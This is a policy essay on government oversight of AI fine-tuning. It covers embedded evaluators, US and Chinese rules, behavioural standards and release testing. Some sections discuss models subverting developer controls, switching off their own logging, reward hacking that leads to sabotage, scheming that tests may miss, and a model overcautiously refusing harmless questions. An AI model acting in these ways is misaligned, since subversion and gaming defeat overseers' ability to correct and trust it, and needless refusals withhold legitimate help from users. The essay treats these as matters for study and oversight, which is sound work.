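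The company and the evaluators also need to agree terms in advance. GovAI's list includes access rights, security rules, and the evaluators' independence and legal protection. A company might restrict copying and require evaluators to use its devices, but promise not to sue them for good-faith testing within the agreed limits. Evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest, and their pay should not depend on what they find. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also asks companies to host several evaluation organisations and let them explain where they disagree with one another or with company staff.

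GovAI recommends a detailed public report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings that merely embarrass it, and the evaluators would state whether the removed material affected their conclusions. The company would publish its own response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepts and reasons for rejecting the others.

Evaluators who found something serious would first report it to a named senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body if the problem remained unresolved. GovAI also wants them to be able to report the most serious cases to government, but treats this as an addition to the basic arrangement and accepts that it may be hard to set up while participation is voluntary. For anyone who wants public oversight, this is the weakest part of the design. Evaluators who found a model cheating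 could tell the company and eventually the public, but the arrangement would give neither them nor a regulator the power to stop the training.

### Access is not evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises an obvious objection to these inspections. An evaluator can have permission to open every file and still learn nothing that helps anyone decide whether a model is safe. For example, someone could read training transcripts for months without knowing what would count as a bad result. The public might also take the evaluator's presence as a sign of safety.

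Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a good reply, which is to build inspections around the developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. Suppose a company claims that its monitors catch at least 95% of attempts by an agent to switch off its own logging. If evaluators stage 100 varied attempts and the monitors catch 80, the claim is almost certainly false. The evaluators need access to the monitors to establish this, and that access is useful because they have a definite claim to test.

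The idea predates the current proposals. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argued that regulation should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, such as that the testers have drawn out the model's full abilities, or that a test task is a good substitute for the real danger. Barnett and Thiergart thought developers could not yet justify many of these assumptions well, so a regulator that adopted their approach might find developers admitting this.

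A company that writes its own claims may choose ones that are easy to support. Apollo avoids this by specifying claims that every frontier developer should be able to make. All four concern subversion, which means an attempt by a model to undermine the measures that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that developers must be able to make all of them confidently if they are to continue safely:

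1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. The developer would detect any reasoning about subversion.

These claims depend on one another. A clean record of internal use is weak evidence if the developer couldn't have detected subversive reasoning, and good test results are less reassuring if the model recognised the tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) applies the same four questions at OpenAI. The claim about training most clearly requires records from fine-tuning.

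### What could confirm or refute the claim about training

The claim is easier to refute than to confirm. The most direct evidence against it would be an attempt in which the model subverted its developer's controls and was rewarded for it. Inspectors would need more than the transcript to recognise such an attempt.

Under the group-average method described earlier, a model might make eight attempts at a software task. In one, it switches off the program that records its actions and then completes the task, earning 1 point. If the other seven attempts fail, the average is 0.125, so the subversive attempt counts for +0.875 and training makes similar behaviour more likely. If all eight succeed, it counts for zero and training does not reinforce it. The transcript of the subversive attempt could be identical in both cases, which is one reason why, as Apollo Research points out, inspectors need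 to know the training objective, the size of each group and how the developer filters out bad attempts.

Transcripts also show only what the model tried. An environment might reward subversion that the model has not yet discovered, so inspectors should test the environments too. They could tell a capable model to cheat or disable a safeguard and see whether it still earned a high score. If they found no flaws of this kind in a random sample of 300 environments, they could say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the developer's environments had one. A developer with 50,000 environments might still have nearly 500 faulty ones, and this estimate would exclude any flaws the inspectors did not know how to find.

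Inspectors would also have to distinguish subversion from ordinary reward hacking, which does not necessarily involve an attempt to escape the developer's control. Reward hacking still matters because, in experiments cited by Charnock and colleagues, models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage other work.

Comparing checkpoints can help inspectors decide where to look. If one checkpoint rarely talks about gaining power and the next does so often, inspectors can examine the training data used between the two. Apollo suggests starting with small sections like this, or with old training runs, so that companies reveal fewer current secrets. The data may show that one faulty set of example answers caused the change, which the developer can remove. A slight pressure spread across hundreds of environments would be harder to correct, and Apollo worries that developers will accept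 the simpler explanation too readily. Tests on checkpoints alone cannot settle which explanation is right, because they show what a model does on the evaluator's tasks, not what its actual training rewarded.

The developer's interventions also matter. When a run goes wrong, the developer may repair a scoring rule and return to an earlier checkpoint, or add training examples meant to overwrite the bad behaviour. Either response can be sensible. But if the developer repeatedly finds alarming thoughts in the model's reasoning and adds examples of more pleasant reasoning each time, the alarming thoughts may disappear from the transcripts while the tendency behind them remains. Apollo therefore wants developers to log each intervention and what prompted it, and to share the log with outside reviewers.

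The claim would be more credible if the environments resisted attempts to exploit them, subversion earned no advantage in the transcripts, and the log showed few signs that the developer had trained warning signs out of view. It is not clear how much more credible. Apollo admits that nobody knows how much intervention of this kind is acceptable, and that because scheming has not yet emerged in ordinary development, it is unclear how to test for it correctly even with perfect access. The Brookings objection still has some force, because inspectors with a precise claim and full access might find strong evidence that training had gone wrong but could not yet give equally strong assurance that it had gone well.

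### Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act

In July 2026 Apollo doubted that regulation would arrive in time to make inspections of training mandatory, so it focused on voluntary arrangements. Pressure for legislation grew after that summer's incidents. In a September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before companies use them internally or release them.

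The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment. Embedding them could address a weakness in current government testing. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, lists CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, among the evaluators that lack the time and access to test models rigorously.

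Requiring tests before internal deployment involves the government earlier, but not necessarily from the start of fine-tuning. In a twelve-week run, evaluators would have to test a checkpoint from week 7 before staff could use it, but if the company gave staff no checkpoints until week 12, the first required test might not happen until then. Evaluators already working in the building would be well placed to follow the run from the beginning, provided the final law gave them access to training records as well as models.

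Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how quickly companies' models grow more capable, or limit the inputs used to develop them. A limit on inputs might cover the computing used for reinforcement learning, which would affect fine-tuning more directly than a test before deployment would. CAISI could set minimum levels of human oversight too, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

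Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the emergency power as a targeted authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". States could still pass stronger laws.

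The SAFE AI Act has two main alternatives in Congress. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but leave the testing to independent organisations. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, but think its timetable is its biggest problem.

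The bill would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary the power to issue emergency halting orders, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not begin until July 2028. If the embedded evaluators were among them, the Secretary could order a company to stop but would have no government staff inside it to warn that an order was needed. Until the evaluators arrived, any warning would have to come from the company, a whistleblower or a private evaluator whose contract allowed it.

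## The case for setting rules on model behaviour at the fine-tuning stage

Inspectors who find that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent can warn the company, and some bills would let the government block the release. Neither step determines how the model should behave. Supporters of behavioural rules want the government to decide part of this, for example by requiring models to refuse certain requests or pass a safety test, while leaving the training method to the company.

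### Four ways to shape a model

In *Focusing on Fine-Tuning* (2024), Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued that fine-tuning is the best stage for addressing many of generative AI's problems. Ohm compared four ways of shaping a model's output. Pre-training and fine-tuning change the model itself. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged and steers the model through the prompt, which may include instructions or worked examples. Filtering uses separate software to block or rewrite prompts and answers.

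If a court orders a company to stop its chatbot repeating a false accusation against a named person, the company could remove the accusation from its pre-training data and retrain the model from scratch. This would cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars on Ohm's figures and would probably miss some copies of the accusation. An instruction in the prompt costs almost nothing, but it disappears at the end of the session unless the company attaches it to every conversation. A filter that blocks the person's name would work for every user, and the company could easily demonstrate it to the court. But it might miss a nickname, and it wouldn't apply to anyone who obtained the model without the surrounding software. Fine-tuning can cost anything from a few dollars to millions, and it changes the weights, so the correction stays in any copy of the model.

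Fine-tuning can be cheap because the model can already use language and needs to learn only one more thing. Ohm cited an experiment in which 80 handwritten questions and answers made a model less likely to produce text that conflicted with its developer's chosen values. At OpenAI's prices in early 2024, training GPT-3.5 on 10,000 short examples cost about $8.

Cleaning pre-training data is much less precise than fine-tuning. When Google built a large text collection called C4, it threw out every page containing a term from a list of obscene words and phrases. The list included "gay sex", so the filter removed a disproportionate number of pages on LGBTQ subjects, and Ohm doubted that it removed much offensive material.

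Ohm also thought that fine-tuning suited the way courts and regulators work. Engineers choosing among billions of documents for pre-training can do little with a law that requires models to be "fair". During fine-tuning they can make one change, test the result and try again. A judge who wants to stop a single defamatory claim can order a narrow correction and worry less about affecting the model's other behaviour.

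Some complaints are about pre-training itself. If a company broke copyright or data protection law by training on certain documents, changing the model's answers afterwards doesn't undo the breach. Very general features of a model may also need to be changed during pre-training. Ohm's example was the Chinese government's complaint that Chinese models leaned towards Western and pro-democracy views. If the cause was the large share of English text in the training data, changing the mix might work better than correcting answers later.

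The evidence Ohm reviewed on racial and other social bias was mixed. One study found that fine-tuning could correct inherited bias with little or no loss of accuracy, while other work found that models performed better on standard tests if developers dealt with bias in pre-training. Some evidence even supported leaving biased text in the pre-training data, because it gave fine-tuning a clear target. Ohm thought it was too early to choose between the two stages and expected a combination to work best.

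Fine-tuning is also less precise than the court example suggests. Training a model not to defame someone might make it worse at maths or slightly more racist, and nobody can reliably predict these side effects. Users look for ways round each correction, so the company has to keep making more corrections. Anyone with the weights can also try to remove a correction with further training.

Ohm wrote before reinforcement learning took up a large share of frontier computing, so the general claim that fine-tuning is cheap is out of date. A small correction to a finished model may still cost little to train. But its side effects are unpredictable, so the company might have to repeat many of its tests, and this could cost more than the correction.

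### One point of intervention

*Towards a sane compromise on AI*, a series of essays on the website From the New World, goes further by proposing that every government agency with rules about AI content should apply them at one point, the end of fine-tuning. The rules could cover weapons of mass destruction, privacy, medical information, fraud, misinformation, mental health, threats and discrimination. It takes no position on what the rules should require.

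The main aim is to protect research. If a government imposes a rule early, everything the company does afterwards has to work around it, whereas a rule at the end doesn't affect earlier work. Developers would also have a single set of demands to meet. The second essay on From the New World cites work by the researcher David Rozado as evidence that late changes are enough. He altered ChatGPT's political preferences for less than $300 in computing costs.

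This plan relies on a clear division between research, which happens in pre-training, and values, which come later. Reinforcement learning has blurred that division, especially where a developer teaches coding and honesty in a single stage, as Kaplan described. A rule applied throughout fine-tuning would therefore affect the research the plan is meant to protect. If the rule applied only at the end, it would be much like testing the finished model and ordering the developer to retrain it if it failed.

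The list also combines different kinds of problems. Rozado's experiment is good evidence that a small amount of training can change the opinions a model expresses, but much weaker evidence about biological weapons, because a model trained to refuse may still have the dangerous knowledge. A regulator with power over misinformation would have to decide which disputed claims were true.

### Publishing the intended behaviour

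Nathan Lambert, who works on post-training, proposed a lighter rule in a post on Interconnects, under which governments would require developers to publish their model specifications but would not decide their contents. He thought most AI regulation should deal with applications, and saw post-training as the part of development closest to where harm is likely to occur.

With a specification, outsiders can tell whether a company chose a model's behaviour or failed to train the model as it intended. Suppose someone gets poisoning advice from a chatbot by claiming to be a nurse. If the specification tells the model to trust such claims, the company chose the behaviour the poisoner exploited, and Lambert thinks the company could reasonably bear more liability. If the specification forbids the answer and the poisoner tricked the model into giving it, the training failed. At first, Lambert would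 put more weight on audits and transparency than on financial damages.

Lambert considered publishing specifications among the disclosures that would expose the fewest trade secrets, because companies could do it without revealing their training data. When his post appeared, only OpenAI had published one. The EU's code of practice has since required signatories to give their specifications to the AI Office, though not to publish them.

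A specification records only how the company wanted its model to behave. Lambert recognised a similar gap in Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model using written principles, because it is unclear whether the finished model's behaviour matches them. A regulator would have to read specifications and test models against them. It would also need a way to deal with vague specifications, since a promise to "handle medical questions responsibly" would be almost impossible to break.

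### China's standards for training and testing

China already regulates this stage in detail. Providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a filing through their local internet regulator, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The process includes a security assessment and also covers fine-tuned versions of existing models. By 30 June 2026, 988 services had completed it, as the consultancy AppInChina reported in *What is China's AIGC Filing?*

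Providers also have legal duties that cover training. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, lists duties to use lawfully sourced data in pre-training and later optimisation, set clear rules for labelling data, and check that the labels are accurate.

Much of the detail is in three national standards that the government issued in April 2025 and that took effect that November. They are formally recommended rather than compulsory, but the main one is meant to support the filing process. This standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), lists 31 risks and requires developers to treat the safety of a model's answers as one of the main measures of quality during training. It also suggests fine-tuning on data labelled for safety and retesting the model after each update.

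The standard is particularly strict about annotation, the work of labelling data and judging answers for use in training. Companies must write separate rules for labels used to teach a skill and labels used to make answers safer. Annotators must pass an assessment that covers the relevant laws, and nobody may review their own work. At least one reviewer must approve each safety label. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) is devoted to annotation.

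The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) covers fine-tuning data. Companies must filter this data until it contains no known safety risks, and assessors check at least 10% of the filtered data or 1,000 items. When a company trains on text from another AI service, it must record the provider, the version and the date. It must also keep and publish a history of when it fine-tuned the model and what it changed. Data used for alignment must be consistent with "human values or ethics", but a formal system for checking this is optional in the assessment.

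The main standard sets these numerical tests:

| What assessors check | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | 10% of the company's records on its sources | No source used if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy" |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
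| The model's answers | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of the 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The 90% test applies to the model's output before any other software has processed it. A company can't pass by putting a good filter around a badly behaved model, so it has a strong reason to change the model through training.

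The tests are less demanding for any single danger. The test bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, but as few as 50 may cover the promotion of terrorism or extremism. A random sample of 1,000 would then contain about 25 of them. A model could fail all 25 and still pass, because the standard allows 100 bad answers. The refusal test has the same weakness. As few as 20 of its 500 questions may cover this risk, so a sample of 300 would contain about 12, and the standard allows 15 failures. Overall pass rates like these can keep most answers acceptable but are poorly suited to preventing a rare catastrophe.

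The list of risks helps explain the design. Its first category, violations of "socialist core values", groups inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image with promoting terrorism. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) concludes that the standards reflect the leadership's worries about content the Communist Party objects to. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* notes that "safety" in the draft rules on training data included censoring criticism of Party rule.

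The questions that a model should answer strengthen this control. They must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A company would fail if its model refused every political question, so it has to train the model to give answers that also avoid the listed risks.

It is unclear how closely companies follow the standards, and CSET doubts that they will always do so while rushing to release new models. *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly bulletin of the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, reports that in the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the internet regulator dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. That number doesn't measure how many companies meet the requirements for fine-tuning data.

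### US conditions on government purchases

The US government influences fine-tuning mainly as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts and must acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

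*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued by the director of the White House budget office, turned the principles into contract terms. Agencies must ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. They must also ask for a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, known risks and test results.

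If an agency needs more information, it can ask what the vendor did in pre-training and post-training that would affect factual accuracy. It can also request the standing instructions given to the model, the types of output that filters block, and the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests. Vendors may have to list any training done outside the United States and any changes made to comply with another government's rules. A company that had adjusted its model for the Chinese tests might therefore have to tell the US government. Resellers may also have to disclose their own fine-tuning.

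Agencies should avoid demanding model weights where practicable, but they can end a contract if the vendor breaks the principles and refuses to correct the problem. The guidance isn't binding for national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply it there. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

Lawfare criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves, for not making clear how the government expects a model to be truthful, and for exempting existing contracts. Vought did tell agencies to amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. Still, the government mostly learns what the vendor chooses to report, and agencies get no right to examine checkpoints or training transcripts.

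These are conditions of sale, so a company can refuse them and give up the contract. They could still affect other customers, because a company may train one model to satisfy federal buyers and sell it to everyone if maintaining a separate version for the government is expensive.

The order also shows how hard it is to write a neutrality rule that is itself neutral. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) reports that the order treats "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as one of the ideological biases to keep out of government models. People who see diversity policies as basic fairness would consider that classification political. Another administration could keep the order's two principles and reverse what they mean in practice.

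### From correcting danger to dictating opinion

A developer can use the same methods to train a model to refuse to explain how to build a bomb or to refuse to criticise a president. Once a regulator can order such training and check that it worked, only the law prevents the regulator from using the same system for political ends. Rozado's experiment suggests that cost would not prevent this.

A government order to one large developer could change the answers that millions of people receive, and they might not notice. People who look for a banned web page can see that it is gone, but a fine-tuned model can give a smooth, confident answer with no sign of what it leaves out.

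The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that AI tools are speech because they express their developers' views and choices. They also help users express themselves. On this view, an order to change a model's answers restricts the speech of both the company and its customers, even when officials describe it as a safety measure.

Cato also worries about indirect pressure. A company facing heavy penalties may restrict lawful speech to protect itself, which Cato calls collateral censorship. For example, a ban on helping people build biological weapons could lead a cautious company to train its model to refuse ordinary questions about viruses. A regulator could reduce this problem by limiting how often models refuse harmless questions, as the Chinese standard does, but the regulator would have to choose those questions without a political purpose.

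A safety power can be very broad. In June 2026, for example, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over an alleged safety vulnerability. The government did not order Anthropic to change any opinions. But the order was so complex to apply that Anthropic suspended access to both models for all its customers, according to the Cato Institute, which called the government's evaluation obscure and debatable.

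Supporters of behavioural rules could answer by limiting the power to a short list of severe harms. Cato suggests something similar, asking that rules suppress no content beyond a limited set of named catastrophic harms. A regulator can test whether a model gives useful help with a nerve agent without taking a position on immigration or abortion. Misinformation and mental health, both listed in the *Sane compromise* essays, would give officials much more room for political judgment.

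But such lists can be expanded. A reader commenting on the first of those essays asked why a government that could restrict information about nuclear weapons couldn't also restrict misinformation. A catch-all clause makes expansion easy, and the Chinese list has one for any "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". A safer law would name each harm and require a legislative vote to add another. A determined majority could still add harms, but a regulator could not expand its own powers without the legislature's approval.

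A government could also require disclosure without regulating content, as Lambert proposed. Companies could then take different positions on disputed subjects, and customers could compare them. The order on "woke AI" partly reflects this approach by allowing ideological judgments that the user can readily see. However, officials can use disclosure to exert pressure. Under the budget office guidance, an agency collects a vendor's bias tests to decide whether its model is neutral enough to buy. Disclosure is safest when the government can't punish a company for the lawful views it discloses.

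Cato would also require officials to publish relevant communications with AI companies, with exceptions for classified and private information. Governments can influence companies through private phone calls and veiled threats, a practice known as jawboning, which leaves no formal rule for anyone to challenge. Senators Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden introduced the JAWBONE Act in June 2026 to address the problem.

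Court review could provide a further check. A regulator that wanted to change a model's behaviour would have to issue a written order, name the harm and present its evidence to a judge. The judge could ask whether a narrower correction would be enough, which fits Ohm's preference for small, targeted changes. Review works less well when speed matters. A company ordered to withdraw a model immediately may lose months of business before it wins its case, and a regulator that has to wait for a judge may act too late to prevent an attack. One compromise would allow short emergency orders that expire unless a court confirms them.

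Given these limits, the case for behavioural rules is strongest for a few severe harms that testers can define clearly. It is much weaker for bias and misinformation, where disclosure carries less risk of political control than rules would.

### What the Great American AI Act draft would do

Congress has considered the danger of political control only briefly. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would also override some state laws, as Axios reported in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

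Its main safety rules concern catastrophic risk. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire licensed auditors to check whether they followed it and whether it was adequate. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day. Focusing on catastrophic risk leaves less room for political demands than a general power over content would. Cato still fears that penalties, strict auditors and nominally voluntary government standards could together push companies to restrict lawful speech.

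Section 141 of the draft, "Preventing Censorship and Protecting Free Speech", would order a study of how the government encourages or pressures AI companies to moderate content or limit expression. The study would have to recommend legislation that gives people a remedy against unlawful censorship, including transparency requirements and oversight. But the section would not ban such pressure, make officials disclose it or create a right to sue. The Secretary of Commerce would carry out the study, even though the draft would place CAISI, the body that licenses the auditors, in the Commerce Department.

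## The case for testing only the finished model

Behavioural rules and inspections both involve the government before a company has settled what its model will be like. A third group would keep officials out until the model is ready for release, then have them test it thoroughly.

Their first reason is that the public deals only with the released model, and many of an earlier checkpoint's faults may be gone by release. In the invented twelve-week run described earlier, the developer repaired a scoring rule in week 8, and reviewers then found far less cheating. If the repair worked, a warning from officials in week 7 would have been accurate for that checkpoint but not for the released model. A test of the finished product can also include the filters and monitors around the model, which the company may not have built halfway through training.

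Checkpoints are also hard to judge. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a model's abilities and tendencies are hardest to establish during training, and that some may not be settled until training ends. If testers need three weeks to find out whether the week 4 checkpoint can help someone build a biological weapon, they will finish in week 7, after the company has replaced it.

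A test before release leads to one decision about one version of the model, and the company knows in advance when it has to be ready. Officials who follow the training have no set point for a decision, so they would have to judge repeatedly whether an odd result justified a warning, and engineers would have to stop work to answer their questions.

Officials who watch development also share responsibility for it. Suppose an inspector reads about a change to the scoring rules and doesn't object, and the released model later causes serious harm. The company can tell a court that the government knew about the change, and the agency has a reason to defend its inspector's judgment. An examiner who first sees the model when it is finished is freer to fail it, although approving a release also makes the agency partly responsible for the model.

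People who find this case persuasive disagree about what the government should do instead of overseeing fine-tuning. Some want a mandatory test before release, others want to regulate the company as a whole, and others think existing law and competition are enough.

### How the United States reviews models before release

The main working example is the American system of 2026, which grew out of voluntary agreements. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, announced testing agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI.

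The White House was by then considering a larger role, partly because Anthropic's Mythos model had proved able to find and exploit security weaknesses in software. An early draft of an executive order reportedly included a 90-day review before release. The administration shelved that draft in May after lobbying from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, as AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026) recounts.

President Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model "under development" crosses the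 threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

The 30 days therefore come before the partners get the model, and the public may wait longer. This order can give defenders a head start. A power company with early access could search its own systems for weaknesses before criminals have the same tool.

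In the twelve-week example, a developer that wanted to share its model with partners at the end of week 12 would have to give the government access during week 8 to allow the full 30 days. Officials would then start testing the model with about a month of fine-tuning left. Otherwise, the developer would have to finish the model and wait 30 days before sharing it. The order permits shorter access, and it does not specify whether officials must test the final version.

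The order's test covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing biological viruses could fall below the threshold. CAISI's separate agreements do cover biological risks. The order also rules out using its framework to create a mandatory licence or approval requirement. Hatheway, writing in May when the plan had only been reported in the press, objected that a review with no consequences isn't meaningful oversight.

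### From a voluntary scheme to something like a licence

By autumn, observers no longer described the arrangement as voluntary. In an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) called it a de facto system for licensing models. In December, Hashim and colleagues wrote that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

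A voluntary review becomes a licence in practice if companies won't release a model until officials are satisfied. Companies have reason to wait because they want federal contracts and because the government can disrupt a product without any licensing law, as it showed in June by using export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Informal approval can also leave a company unsure of the criteria, the deadline and how to appeal, which a formal licence would normally set out.

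Outsiders know little about how the process works. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of the process were confidential. Two months later the administration still hadn't published the framework. Conner's list of open questions included which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would be a serious problem for the UK AI Security Institute, which depends on access to American models.

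The threshold is classified as well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the order does not publicly define a covered frontier model or say how to become a trusted partner. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models, while government agencies still make the final decision. It also proposes that the government's standards institute publish criteria for partners.

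Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a developer could train its model on published test questions and hackers could learn from them. It is harder to see why the public shouldn't know which models the government has tested or whether it asked for changes.

Under the order's published text, officials see a model in training only if the developer invites them. They have no right to a series of checkpoints or to training records, and the order doesn't mention internal use. The 30 days count back from a planned release to partners, so a company that kept a model entirely for itself would have no date to count from. The unpublished framework might go further.

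The administration has since asked companies for more. In October it announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). On 3 December the task force's chairs and AI company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of December. The auditors could examine internal use if their contracts allow it, but a company that misses the deadline would not break any law.

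### Making the test mandatory

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced the same day, would turn informal approval into a legal requirement, so companies could not skip the review and officials would have a legal basis for refusing approval.

Schiff doesn't seem to think a test at release is enough. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law to require them at every company.

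In early June, OpenAI proposed a mandatory but much less binding test in a blueprint for federal legislation. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had the expertise and capacity. It would examine each model's abilities, its safeguards and the overall risk of the deployed system. It could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

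In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) concludes that the "mandatory" evaluation is closer to advice. Without the power to withhold permission, CAISI would be a well-funded government testing team whose findings the company must disclose. Khan thinks this is workable for most risks, because bad publicity and the threat of lawsuits give companies a reason to heed the findings. The arrangement is weakest for catastrophes, because a published warning doesn't stop the release and damages awarded afterwards can't undo a biological attack.

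The deadline makes the problem worse. Suppose the law allows 30 days for each evaluation, CAISI can handle two models at a time, and four companies submit models on the same day. By day 30, CAISI has evaluated two models and hasn't started on the other two, but the companies may now release them anyway. This illustrates Khan's point that the requirement would restrict companies least when the agency was busiest. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. But if companies always had to wait for approval, a slow agency could hold back a harmless model for months.

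A serious argument for OpenAI's design is that no single official could stop a company from publishing a model, which limits the political pressure officials could apply through the test. But nobody in government could stop the release of a dangerous model either. Anthropic's framework, published about a week later, takes the opposite approach and would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests.

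Khan also criticises the order in which OpenAI's blueprint might take effect. The blueprint would override state laws on the risks its federal tests are meant to cover, but those tests rely on methods that don't exist yet. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's progress at improving itself, and the blueprint never defines "severe risk". If Congress cancelled the state laws first, companies could face neither working state rules nor a working federal test. This objection applies to any version of release testing, because a test gives one clear decision only if the agency knows what counts as failing.

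### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, would apply the rules to the company. Their sample legal text would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion (an illustrative figure) on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

They argue that AI developers are more like banks than drug companies, because developers constantly change their models and connect them to other systems. Regulators can approve each drug because it changes little once it has left the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight.

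Some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a new training method from a developer with poor security. Or a developer might have one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but has no dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has some. Each could pass its own test, but the two could be dangerous when used together.

Rules based on a model's traits can also discourage testing. If a company's legal duties began when it found that its model was deceptive, it would have a reason not to look. A spending threshold avoids this, because the company is covered whatever it finds. The threshold could still miss a smaller firm that built something dangerous cheaply, for example by fine-tuning an open-weight model.

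Ball and Ramakrishnan reject the individual model as the trigger for regulation, but the duties they have in mind could still cover how a company trains, tests, stores and deploys its models. They take no position on how strict these duties should be. The duties might require only a published safety plan, or they could include the inspections that supporters of release testing want to avoid.

Congress has started to adopt parts of this approach. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act, since revised, required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework covering deployment and internal use decisions, register with the government, and pay for an annual independent audit. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators considered combining a duty of care for companies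 with a power to block unsafe models.

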